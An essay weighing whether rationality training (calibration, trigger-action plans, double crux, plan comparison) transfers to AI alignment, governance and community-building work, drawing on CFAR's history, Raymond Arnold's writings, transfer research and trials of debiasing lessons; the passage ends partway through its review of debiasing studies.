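# Do Rationality Skills Transfer to AI Governance, Technical Alignment Research and Community Building?

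## The claim, and what would count as transfer

Rationality skills are general methods for forming accurate beliefs and choosing effective actions. Examples include putting a number on one's confidence and writing down several plans before picking one. The people who teach these methods intend them for use in any subject, and some think the skills matter most for people trying to make advanced AI safe.

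Alignment work, broadly defined, comes in three kinds. Technical researchers study how to build AI systems that do what people intend. People in governance work on laws, standards and strategy. Community builders recruit, train and organise people for the other two. The daily work in these jobs is very different, so one set of lessons could improve all three only if there is transfer, which means using something learned in one setting to do better in a different one. Psychologists have argued about transfer for more than a century.

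The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a California nonprofit founded in 2012, tied its mission to AI safety in December 2016. CFAR reports in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that it ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020, and it announced two new pilot workshops after a pause of about five years. Anna Salamon (2016), CFAR's cofounder and its director at the time, argued in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that the field lacked good shared reasoning more than it lacked supporters. CFAR would therefore "spread general-purpose thinking skills, not our current opinions". Making a safe AI is a research problem, she reasoned, and nobody yet holds an opinion that would solve it if enough people copied it, so the ability to find the truth has to spread instead.

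Salamon aimed first at AI students, researchers and project managers, and at students in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. But her claim reached further. She asked readers whether they would rather reason badly themselves or die at the hands of a scientist or policy-maker who did. Under her follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, a reader asked whether to send policy, networking and management people who would never do research, and the reply was that CFAR would "love to help those people train".

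More than a year earlier, CFAR had made the bolder claim, in a grant summary, that leaders in alignment had found practice in overcoming cognitive biases "crucial to progress in the field". Kumar (2016) later posted the summary in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The grant, which the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists under 2015, was $111,757 for a workshop for 45 promising AI students. The summary names no leader and describes no case, so it is good evidence of what CFAR believed but of little else.

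Raymond Arnold made the broadest version of the claim in 2024, when he had just spent six weeks trying to design his own training programme. He works at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference venue owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. His *Rationality Research Report* sets the goal of more and better hours of thought about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. That thinking includes technical alignment research, "macrostrategy" (the study of which overall course to take), policy, governance, and decisions about what infrastructure the field should build.

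Arnold also wants general skills because mentors are scarce, which would make training that needs no mentor from the trainee's own field very valuable. This reasoning holds only if the skills are in fact general, and he is not sure they are. He found what he had heard about transfer research discouraging, but thought it common sense that strategy and quick updating on new information must be learnable and useful in many fields.

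### What the training teaches

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. People practise it by answering questions, giving each answer a probability and then checking which answers were correct. About eight in ten of the answers they gave 80% should be correct. A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score, which for one yes-or-no event is (p − o)², where p is the probability someone gave the event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A person who said 0.5 about something that then happened scores 0.25, and a person who said 0.4 scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, which is why a commenter objected when Salamon named CFAR's strategy "Brier boosting". Calibration is only part of accuracy, because someone who answers 50% to every question on an evenly balanced true-or-false quiz is perfectly calibrated but gives no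 indication of which statements are true.

A trigger-action plan ties a small, definite action to a cue. For example, Arnold resolved to write "PROMISING" in his notes whenever an insight felt promising, so that he could return later and make a prediction about it. In a double crux, two people who disagree each look for a belief that, if false, would change their mind on the main question. They try to find one they share, then investigate it. To make a Fermi estimate, one breaks an unknown quantity into factors, roughly guesses each one, and multiplies the guesses.

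Arnold puts the most weight on the skill of comparing several plans. A person states the goal, writes at least five plans that could reach it, lists what each plan assumes, roughly estimates each plan's value, and then improves the plans. He suspects the hardest part is giving up a favourite plan when another comes out well ahead.

Each of these has an imaginable use in all three kinds of alignment work:

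| Skill | Technical research | Governance | Community building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Put odds on an experiment's result before running it | Tell a minister "30%" where the draft had "possible" | Forecast how many course graduates will find jobs in the field |
| Trigger-action plan | On seeing a surprisingly good result, look for a bug | On writing "experts agree", look up who disagrees | On meeting a keen newcomer, send an introduction the same day |
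| Double crux | Find the experiment that would settle a dispute over a safety method | Trace a dispute over licensing to whether firms would move abroad | Trace a dispute over fast growth to whether newcomers stay |
| Fermi estimate | Guess the computing cost before writing the code | Guess how many inspectors a testing regime needs | Guess the cost per person who ends up doing the work |
| Comparing plans | Sketch five approaches before committing to the first | Set a statute beside a technical standard and a voluntary code | Set a fellowship beside a conference on the same budget |

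All fifteen are plausible, but none is evidence. They do show how ordinary the hoped-for benefit is. Looking for a bug takes no brilliance, but it is easy to forget when the result looks wonderful.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Rationality training works" can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that people improve at the task they trained on. For example, after a calibration lesson with quiz questions, they do better on new quiz questions. A stronger meaning is prompted transfer, where people do better on a task unlike the lesson when someone signals that the lesson applies, as when a teacher asks them for probabilities on questions about next year's elections. The strongest is unprompted transfer to open problems, where people do better work on questions nobody has answered and use the skill without being reminded.

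Proponents need the strongest meaning of transfer. Salamon's argument starts from the premise that safe AI is an unsolved research problem, and Arnold wants to help people with "confusing problems at the edge" of their ability. Nobody tells a researcher choosing a topic for the next three years to compare five plans first, and a policy analyst with a memo due on Friday has no answer key to check it against.

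*Transfer*, a review of the psychology for biology teachers, splits transfer into three steps: a person must recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it correctly, and apply it to the new case. A prompt removes the need for the first step and often much of the second. A study that prompts people therefore mostly tests whether they can apply the skill, and could find a solid benefit even if none of its participants would have used the skill unprompted.

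Failure to transfer in the weaker senses is strong evidence against transfer in the strongest sense, but success only leaves it possible. People who cannot apply a method when told to will probably not apply it unprompted, unless perhaps they try harder on problems they care about. People can also use a skill without doing better work. For example, someone might write five plans before every project and still keep choosing the wrong one.

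### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is transfer to tasks that closely resemble the training, and far transfer is transfer to tasks that differ from it in subject, setting, time or form. There is no sharp boundary between the two, and researchers have used the terms loosely. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational studies from 2003 to 2009 which found that many did not define transfer. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of brain-training trials with older adults, states that, to the author's knowledge, there is no official method for separating near from far transfer. It counts tests of broad abilities such as memory or processing speed as far transfer, so laboratory tests alone can be enough to show it.

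In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci blamed the long dispute over far transfer on researchers comparing unlike things. To fix this, they proposed nine dimensions for classifying any case. Six describe the context, which can be nearer or farther on each. The other three describe what transfers.

For example, suppose a woman at a weekend workshop spends an hour on a general-knowledge quiz, writes her confidence beside each answer, and finds that she was overconfident. Two years later, while working in a ministry, she writes a memo on whether a licensing rule would drive AI developers abroad.

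| Context dimension | Calibration lesson | Policy memo | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | General knowledge | AI policy, law and economics | Far |
| Physical context | A retreat house | A government office | Far |
| Temporal context | One hour on a Saturday | Two years later | Far |
| Functional context | An exercise with a score | Paid work with consequences | Far |
| Social context | Alone, beside other learners | Drafted alone, then argued over by colleagues | Middling |
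| Modality | One-word answers and a percentage | Several pages of written argument | Middling |

The first remaining dimension is the learned skill, which can range from a fixed procedure to a general principle. The quiz taught a procedure (writing a percentage beside each answer) and a principle (being as confident as your record warrants). Only the principle helps much with the memo, which has no set place for percentages.

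The next dimension, performance change, is the kind of improvement one looks for: speed, accuracy or a different approach. In the quiz, it was the accuracy of her confidence. In the memo, a reader can easily check whether her approach has changed to include giving odds, but a memo with odds can be just as overconfident as one without them.

The last dimension is memory demands. In some tasks, a person only has to carry out a skill when told to. In others, she also has to remember the skill and notice that it applies. The memo requires all three. The same distinction separates prompted from unprompted transfer.

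For comparison, *Transfer* gives the example of a student who takes introductory genetics and, over the winter break, discusses with a relative what colour a baby's eyes will be. The conversation differs from the course in place and form, but the subject matter is nearly the same and only months have passed. The memo is farther from the original training in both subject and time, and proponents of rationality training hope for transfer across that greater distance.

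Judging the distance of transfer still takes some guesswork. *Transfer* describes one experiment in which practice tests helped students apply what they had learned about bat wings to aeroplane design, and another in which practice tests did not help students get from one idea to another in the same section of a textbook chapter. The review calls the bat-to-aeroplane step the nearer of the two. That may be right, since the wings share a principle and the textbook ideas may not have. But this judgement was made after the results were known, and a measure of distance that is adjusted to fit results cannot be used to predict them.

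Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because studies differ so much on the nine dimensions. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but also that nobody had tested the conditions that mattered most for many of the key questions.

### Comparison groups and effect sizes

Suppose that graduates of a rationality workshop go on to do more alignment research than other people their age. The workshop may have caused this, or the difference may be a selection effect, meaning that the workshop attracted people who were already likely to do such research. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* records that CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop from 2012 to 2020, and people willing to pay that and spend four days studying how they think were probably unusual before they arrived.

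A control group, which takes the same tests without the training, shows how much scores would have changed anyway through practice with the test or the passing of time. But if people choose their own group, the selection effect remains. Random assignment removes it because chance determines who gets the training. With enough people, the two groups then start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, but with only twenty people they may well differ.

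The effect size d states how far apart two groups ended up, in units of the ordinary spread of scores:

d = (average of the trained group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ. (The related measure g is d with a correction for small samples.) If d = 0.26 and the control group averages 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the trained group averages 52.6. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person has moved from the 50th percentile of the untrained group to about the 60th, and a randomly chosen trained person scores higher than a randomly chosen untrained person about 57% of the time.

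That is a modest gain, but it could be a very good one for a cheap lesson, depending on what the study counts as success. A d of 0.26 on a quiz about biases might not change anyone's work, while the same d on the quality of research agendas would be worth a great deal of money.

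## Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

The case for teaching the same reasoning methods to researchers, policy analysts and organisers rests on four premises:

1. The three kinds of alignment work share subtasks, such as estimating quantities, choosing among plans and noticing that something is confusing.
2. A course can make people better at these subtasks in general, and not only at the course's own examples.
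3. People will recognise, in the middle of their own work, when to use what they learned.
4. Using it will improve the work.

The argument needs all four premises, and the losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 trainees learn a method, a fifth of those think of it when a suitable problem comes up, and using it improves the result half the time. Then 8 of the 100 do better work on that problem. Trainees will meet many such problems over a career, so the training could still be worth a few days of their time. But someone who is fairly optimistic about most of the premises can still expect very little benefit on any one occasion.

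### What the jobs have in common

The jobs clearly share subtasks if these are described loosely enough, since researchers, policy analysts and conference organisers all make estimates. But practice at one task may not help much with another that fits the same loose description. In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth gave people practice at judging the areas of paper rectangles and then had them judge other shapes and sizes. People improved much less on the new shapes than on the ones they had practised, although both tasks could be described as "judging areas". Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share identical elements.

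This theory allows for transfer between a research lab and a ministry, but anyone who predicts it has to specify which elements the two share. A researcher can use a Fermi estimate to work out what an experiment will cost, and an official can use one to work out how many inspectors a testing regime needs. But their errors will mostly come from the numbers they multiply, and knowing how long a model takes to train doesn't help an official estimate how many sites an inspector can visit in a month. The theory's weakness is the word "element", because if an element can be as abstract as "split it up and multiply", nearly any two tasks share some and the theory predicts little.

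Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist, argued in *Critical Thinking: Why Is It So Hard to Teach?* (2007) that teachers can convince students that they should look at an issue from several sides, but students who know little about the issue will not be able to find those sides. Similarly, anyone can learn to try listing five plans, but someone who has never worked on a licensing law may well write the same plan in five different ways.

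That is a serious objection to training people as generalists and then sending them to whichever field needs staff. It is a weaker objection to teaching people who already know their field, such as the AI researchers Salamon wanted to reach, because the lesson only has to get them to use what they know.

### Whether anyone can teach general rules

In *Teaching Reasoning* (1987), Richard Nisbett and colleagues argued that earlier psychologists had been too pessimistic because they had studied the wrong rules. They thought people can learn an abstract rule and apply it to new subjects if it matches one they already partly use. Much of formal logic doesn't meet this condition. The law of large numbers does, which says that averages from large samples tend to be closer to the truth than averages from small ones. Most people already trust a restaurant's rating more when it comes from two thousand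 reviews than from two, so a teacher only has to make the rule more precise and show how widely it applies. *Transfer Learning in Humans* (2024), a literature review that Arnold commissioned, describes a 1986 experiment in which people who worked through examples of this law did better on new problems.

By Nisbett's test, some rationality skills look easier to teach than others. People already partly use calibration when they bet, and plan comparison when they compare flats before renting one. Double crux may be harder to teach because looking for the belief that would change one's own mind is less natural.

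In a 2023 dialogue with a colleague, *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning*, Arnold had to answer two well-informed sceptics, Philip Tetlock and Bryan Caplan. Tetlock is a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments. Caplan is an economist who argued in *The Case Against Education* (2018) that students seldom apply what they learn beyond the kind of lesson they learned it in. Both had discussed transfer on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

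Arnold said psychologists are known for fooling themselves about their pet theories, so if even they had given up on this one, that was "actually pretty compelling evidence". But the examples were mostly about things like Latin helping with mathematics, which he had never expected to work. His objection has some merit, because Latin and mathematics have so little in common that a failure of transfer between them is weak evidence about whether practice at estimating helps with other estimates.

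Tetlock has also expressed a doubt that is harder to set aside, because it concerns calibration itself. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that "judgment calibrated in one context transfers poorly, if at all, to another", and they told would-be political forecasters not to bother practising on bridge. *Transfer Learning in Humans* reports a search for the research behind this claim, including an inquiry to the Forecasting Research Institute. Tetlock knows forecasting very well, but the only support it found for his doubt was the same finding about bridge.

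The review, based on about twenty hours with the literature, takes a position between Nisbett's and Caplan's. It concludes that far transfer is difficult but does occur, with an effect size of about d = 0.3 on general tests, when people put in a lot of effort over a semester or a year, which is far longer than a CFAR workshop.

### Noticing when a skill applies

Someone can learn a method well and still not think of it when it would help. The classic demonstration uses a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

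In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress, but mines on every road will go off under a large force. He splits his army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. The tumour problem has a similar solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When participants could reread the story and were told to use it, 76% proposed this solution, compared with 8% of those given no story.

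In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, supposedly for a test of recall, with the fortress story in the middle. After a short break they tried the tumour problem. Twelve of them also read a sentence saying that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92%) found the full solution. Of the 15 who did not read that sentence, 3 (20%) were counted as finding it, but two of those gave only a partial solution and said they had not considered using the stories. So perhaps only one of the 15 made the connection unaided.

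The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is far too large to explain by chance. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people without a hint did no better than people who had never read the story. Most participants could use the analogy once they knew there was one, but very few noticed it on their own.

Transfer may be more likely at work than in this experiment. The students spent only minutes on a story they had no reason to think useful, while a trainee can practise a method for months and knows what it is for. The order of events also matters. Christensen and Schunn (2005) let people fail at a problem before showing them a related cue, and people made the connection without being told. A researcher who comes to a workshop after months stuck on a problem is in a similar position. That is a good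 reason to teach people who are already stuck on something, but it does not help with the problems they meet after the workshop.

Arnold makes recognition the last of four steps in his account of how transfer works:

1. People learn to observe their own thoughts and to predict what will happen if they intervene in them, and they check those predictions against reality.
2. They work out how a large skill breaks down into subskills.
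3. They work out how to train each subskill.
4. In a new field, they identify which subskills are relevant and apply them.

He thinks transfer needs every step, which might explain why courses that teach only one or two of them disappoint.

Arnold's example is managing overwhelm, which means having more to keep track of than fits in one's head. In programming, he might need to understand five unfamiliar systems, each with five problems inside it, using about seven slots of working memory. He used to give up and fetch a colleague. Later he learned to log all his thoughts and keep a written model of what was going on. He first identified the skill while reading machine-learning papers, then used it on physics puzzles and in teaching. He also describes how to use it at a fancy dinner where several guests are secretly angry with each other and taking notes would look suspicious. One could move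 the cutlery around as a makeshift notepad, or go to the bathroom and write for five minutes.

Arnold expects people who practise in only one setting to end up with a narrow skill. He expects those who practise in several, and pay attention to what the settings have in common, to do better than average in a new one. This prediction is testable, though his own record at the time was mixed. He had become much better at programming, but over the same years he had also started working in pairs, hired a tutor and begun using ChatGPT. He had been trying for about four years to get better at a video game called Downwell, without noticeable progress.

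The example does suggest that recognition might be easy when a feeling serves as the cue. Overwhelm probably feels much the same in front of a screen as at a dinner table, whereas the fortress and tumour problems had only a hidden structure in common. Skills that begin from a feeling, such as confusion or surprise, may therefore transfer better than skills that begin from the form of a problem. Bauernschmidt likens noticing an analogy to remembering to carry out an intention. People make trigger-action plans to help them remember their intentions.

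Kahneman and Klein conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people have no internal sign by which to tell correct intuitions from faulty ones. If so, people will rarely think of calibration when they most need it, unless they routinely put a number on every forecast, including the ones that seem obvious.

### Why feedback matters

A method may not improve someone's work even if they have learned it well and use it at the right moment. People mostly find out whether a method helps through feedback, and alignment work provides less feedback than most jobs.

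Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied the skill of experts such as firefighters. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. Long-term political forecasters do not meet both, and Kahneman and Klein put the validity of their environment close to zero.

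Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Technical research meets the two conditions in part. Code runs or crashes, and a colleague can find an error in a proof. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that put mathematicians and physicists among the professions in which real expertise develops. But nobody gets quick feedback on whether a safety method will still work on systems far more capable than today's. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are expert at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors, for instance, can be good with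 accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) similarly treats expert intuition as learned within one domain through long training with feedback. A researcher's skill at experiments is therefore weak evidence that her hunches about the field's future are accurate.

In governance, an adviser soon learns whether the minister read the memo and whether the amendment passed, but it takes years to see whether the law made anyone safer, and even then there is nothing to compare it with. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock points out that intelligence analysts who review a past policy on Iraq or Iran cannot rerun history. They have to infer from clues what would otherwise have happened, and some of those clues are themselves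 beliefs about cause and effect. Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly.

Community builders learn within days how many people came to an event and whether they enjoyed it. Predicting who will do good work five years later matters more, but personnel selectors and college admissions officers, who make similar predictions, are on Shanteau's list of poor performers too. Selection can also resemble the typhoid case. A fellowship gives the people it accepts money, mentors and introductions. If they then do well, the selectors seem to have chosen well even if their choices were poor, and nobody sees what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the same help.

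Rationality training may still be worthwhile, because Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and a deliberate method may be the best option where experience cannot train intuition. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) reports that elite experts stand out by using intuition when they can and deliberating when they must. Statistical formulas also tend to beat human judges where cues are weak, partly because a formula weighs the same cues the same way every time. However, building a formula requires a set of similar cases and a measurable result, and most alignment work has neither.

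Kahneman and Klein both recommend one general method, the premortem. A team describes its plan, then imagines that the plan has ended in disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why it failed, and they read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. This partly answers Willingham, because the method draws out what the team already knows about its subject. But the evidence Kahneman and Klein cite shows that people think of more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain, not whether projects then turn out better.

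Arnold's answer to poor feedback is to practise where feedback is good. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, he grants that research on existential risk has some of the worst feedback loops, but predicts that people can still learn to think better about it if they practise hard and learn to invent their own feedback loops. The idea began in 2021 as a training camp. People would spend all day on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of physics puzzles, then on problems in two other subjects as different from physics as possible. Arnold thought that anyone who did well in all three would be reasonably likely to know what they were talking about in alignment.

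Practising on puzzles gives people fast feedback but adds another transfer step. Researchers in a young field can't look up the answer or rely on someone else having checked that the question makes sense, as they can with a physics puzzle.

### Good decisions and good research

Arnold raises a version of this problem in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*. He admires *How to Measure Anything*, a book that teaches calibration and related methods to business people with thousands or millions of dollars at stake. But he says it "notably won't help you (much) with aligning AI", because it teaches good decision-making rather than "research taste in novel domains", the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. He thinks training for novel research needs quite different feedback loops from training for general success in life.

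A commenter on the essay went further, complaining that people use the word "rationality" for several separate projects and so overestimate how much those projects overlap. Choosing well under uncertainty requires a frame, meaning at least a set of options and a way to assign probabilities to outcomes. When researchers are deeply confused about a question, most of their work is finding a frame. Someone asking what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal does not yet know the possible answers, so she cannot start by putting odds on them, as a funder could with three grant applications.

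If this is right, a course in calibration and plan comparison should help most with decisions that are already framed, such as which applicant to hire or which of two bills to support. Community builders and policy staff face many of these decisions. Researchers also face them when deciding whether to drop a project, so they would still benefit somewhat. But the course might not help with the work on unsolved problems that Salamon cared about most. Arnold's own conclusion that research taste needs separate training is another reason to doubt that one set of lessons could serve all three kinds of work.

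### How large the gain could be

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agreed in 2009 that reasoning well is very valuable but thought that most educated people already had most of the benefit. In *Extreme Rationality*, he asked what special techniques add to the ordinary good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person. He guessed that the correlation between those techniques and success in life was "probably closer to 0.1 than to 1".

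His first reason was that good decisions are useless without the willpower to carry them out, so willpower is the real limit for many people. He also argued that people tend to think quite clearly about matters that affect them directly, such as business, even if they are hopeless on politics. Much skill doesn't depend on explicit theory either. A pool champion, for example, would not play better by doing calculus before each shot. Finally, success depends on so many other things, from height to social skills, that he was not sure the techniques mattered more than a good sense of fashion.

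Alexander also experimented on himself. For a few days he noted his conscious decisions and asked whether he had reasoned about each one, whether there was at least a one-in-three chance that a special technique had changed the result, and whether he then did what he had decided. He practically never used the special techniques, and when he did, he did not follow through very consistently. One person's notes over a few days are weak evidence, but they fit what Gick and Holyoak found, and Alexander had studied these techniques and cared about them.

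The first reply to his post listed ordinary mistakes that more training should prevent, such as spending years preparing for a career without looking up the odds of getting the job or what it pays. Someone answered that a reminder of the listed mistakes would do almost as much good as studying rationality. The response was that the list was only a sample, and that it might be better to learn the pattern behind the mistakes than to keep them all in mind. This again depends on recognition, because learning the pattern is worth more than a checklist only if people then spot mistakes that are not on it.

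In *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019), Jacob Falkovich objected that a correlation of 0.1 would be very large. He took data from a survey of Alexander's readers, about a quarter of whom had come from LessWrong, and increased the recorded incomes of that quarter by 25%. The correlation between coming from LessWrong and income rose from −0.01 to 0.02, and the charts from before and after the change looked the same. He calculated that reaching 0.1 would require tripling their incomes.

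It helps to convert the correlation into an effect size. When a quarter of the people are in the trained group, a small correlation r corresponds roughly to

d ≈ r ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75)

so a correlation of 0.1 is a d of about 0.23. That is modest in standard deviations, but incomes vary so much that a fraction of a standard deviation can be a lot of money.

Falkovich's calculation shows that a gain people would certainly notice in their own lives could still not show up in data on a group. It does not show that anyone gained, since he made up the 25% and the real correlation was slightly negative. In the comments, Alexander said he had been arguing against claims of near-miracles, such as becoming a billionaire with minimal work. He was less opposed to the idea that a decent amount of training makes people 10% better at things.

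Falkovich also quoted Alexander defending theory on the grounds that, although people do not need probability theory for everyday life, many fail badly when they reason about politics, philosophy or charity, where they cannot rely on instinct. People cannot rely on instinct in much of alignment work either, so general methods may help more there than in ordinary careers, even though poor feedback makes it harder to tell whether they are helping.

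## Trials of reasoning lessons in classrooms and laboratories

Lessons on reasoning usually help students a little with problems like those in the lessons. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) gathered 54 randomised trials, with 10,941 participants in total, of debiasing training (lessons that aim to reduce a known, systematic error of judgement). For their main result, they pooled 160 effects from 41 of the trials and found an average gain of g = 0.26 over the control groups, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.39. That interval would put the average trained student between about the 56th and 65th percentiles of an untrained class.

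The true average may well be lower. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported a trial that could distort its result. They also saw some risk that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They left open how deep the learning is and whether any of it transfers beyond the classroom.

Some errors were much easier to reduce than others. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two of the reviewers report that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, which is encouraging for anyone who teaches calibration. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, hardly decreased. Students could understand it and still do it. The representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical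 case, also seemed hard to overcome.

This is a problem for the claim about alignment work, because confirmation bias interferes with testing one's own hypotheses, which is one of the main skills that proponents want to teach. Feedback may explain part of the difference, since a quiz can show someone that only six in ten of her "90% sure" answers were right, but it is much harder to show her the evidence she never looked for.

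The two reviewers also say that games worked better than lectures and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one. They write that lectures on bias were "like lectures about swimming without ever getting in the pool". Michael Noetel, a psychologist on the team, stresses practice and feedback over explanation in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025). If the reviewers compared results from different trials, as meta-analyses usually do, the trials with games may also have differed in other ways, such as training length or choice of test.

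### A semester of critical thinking

One recent field experiment found effects several times larger than that average. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 students in three other introductory philosophy classes at the same university. The critical thinking classes taught five rules:

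- **Causation:** do not infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- **Regression:** expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- **Sunk costs:** ignore time and money you cannot get back.
- **Opportunity costs:** before choosing an option, consider what else you could do.
- **Gambler's fallacy:** do not expect independent events, such as coin flips, to even out a past streak.

The teaching had two phases. In the commitment phase, students met a case so easy that nearly everyone applied the rule without help. For instance, someone eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Students explained what was wrong with this reasoning, and the teacher invited them to commit to the rule behind their explanation. They also got a rhyme or slogan to remember it by, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses." The authors have taught thousands of students,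 and none has publicly refused to commit to a rule at this stage.

The recognition phase took up the rest of the semester. Students worked through many harder cases, with problems for different rules mixed together so that they could not infer the rule from the day's topic. A case about capital punishment and one about an exercise programme might both need the causal rule. When students missed it, the teacher reminded them of the easy case they had already agreed on. This gave them direct practice at noticing when a rule applies, the step where most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed.

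In the test, students read a few facts and a conclusion, then rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). Every conclusion in the table below had weak support or none, so lower ratings are better. The last column covers only the students who answered a follow-up survey 16 months after the course.

| Rule | Trained, start → end of term | Comparison, start → end of term | d at end of term | Trained / comparison, 16 months later |
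|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 | 0.91 | 3.39 / 4.98 |
| Regression | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 | 1.42 | 3.18 / 4.25 |
| Sunk costs | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 | 2.01 | 1.86 / 4.17 |
| Opportunity costs | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 | 1.35 | 2.32 / 4.95 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 | 0.18 | 1.86 / 2.52 |

Four of the five rules show large gains. The exception is the gambler's fallacy, where both groups did well at the start and had little room to improve.

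A class on faulty arguments might teach people to reject every argument, so Bishop and colleagues also had students rate two sound ones. The causal question described a law in Moldova after which crime fell by 3%. The sound version added that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. At the end of term, trained students distinguished the weaker evidence from the stronger, rating the faulty version 2.73 and the sound one 3.97. Comparison students found the weaker evidence slightly more convincing (4.65 against 4.24). Sixteen months later, trained students rated the second sound argument somewhat lower than comparison students did (5.57 against 6.27), so the course may have left a little general scepticism, but this cannot explain most of the gain.

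The follow-up used new questions. The sunk-cost question, which had been about a beach-house deposit, was now about a country deciding whether its past losses were a reason to continue a war. Only 94 of the 397 students answered, and 28 of those had been trained. The response rate was about the same in both groups, and the trained students who replied had scored much like the rest of their class at the end of term, so it is less likely that the missing students skewed the results. But 28 people is a small sample for a claim about lasting change.

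Bishop and colleagues report effects of 0.83 to 1.06 at this point for the four rules that improved. These figures seem to come from a test of all three rounds of answers together, so they include the gains at the end of term. In the last round alone, the averages differed by about 0.6 standard deviations for regression and 1.5 for opportunity costs. Most of the learning lasted, but some of it faded a good deal. Among the students who replied, the gap on regression shrank from 2.8 points to 1.1, while the gap on opportunity costs barely changed.

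Students chose their own classes, so selection may have affected the results. The two groups had almost the same scores at the start, which rules out the simplest version of this effect, in which better reasoners signed up for critical thinking. Perhaps the students who signed up were keener to learn these rules, but keenness would need a very strong effect to produce gains this large in one group and none in the other. The effect of the method is harder to separate from that of the teacher. There were only two trained classes, and one of the authors taught both, so we can't tell how well another teacher would do with the same plan.

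The test also limits what the large effect sizes can show. Each rule had one question per round, always in the same format, and students answered the same questions at the start and end of term. The sunk-cost question was whether a non-refundable deposit "is a factor that weighs in favor of going to the beach". Anyone who remembers the rule can answer it. The effect size on such a question can be very large simply because few students knew the rule before the class and most knew it afterwards. A d of 2.01 shows that the students learned the rule and could recognise a plain case of it, but not that they would abandon a failing project of their own.

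### An hour with a game or a video

Much shorter training can also produce large effects, at least on tests designed to accompany it. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments funded by a research agency of the US intelligence services. They randomly assigned adults in Pittsburgh to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. In the first game, the player looks for a missing neighbour and clears her of a crime, while judging other characters and testing hunches on limited evidence. After each level, experts explain the biases involved, and the player gets a personal score and practice problems.

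The first experiment covered three biases: confirmation bias, the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation, and the belief that one is less biased than other people. Among the 243 people who completed the session, overall bias fell by 1.68 standard deviations with the game and 0.69 with the video. Eight weeks later, the reductions among those who returned were 1.11 and 0.66. The second experiment covered three other biases, and the video did almost as well as the game. After twelve weeks, the reductions were 1.07 with the video and 1.16 with the game.

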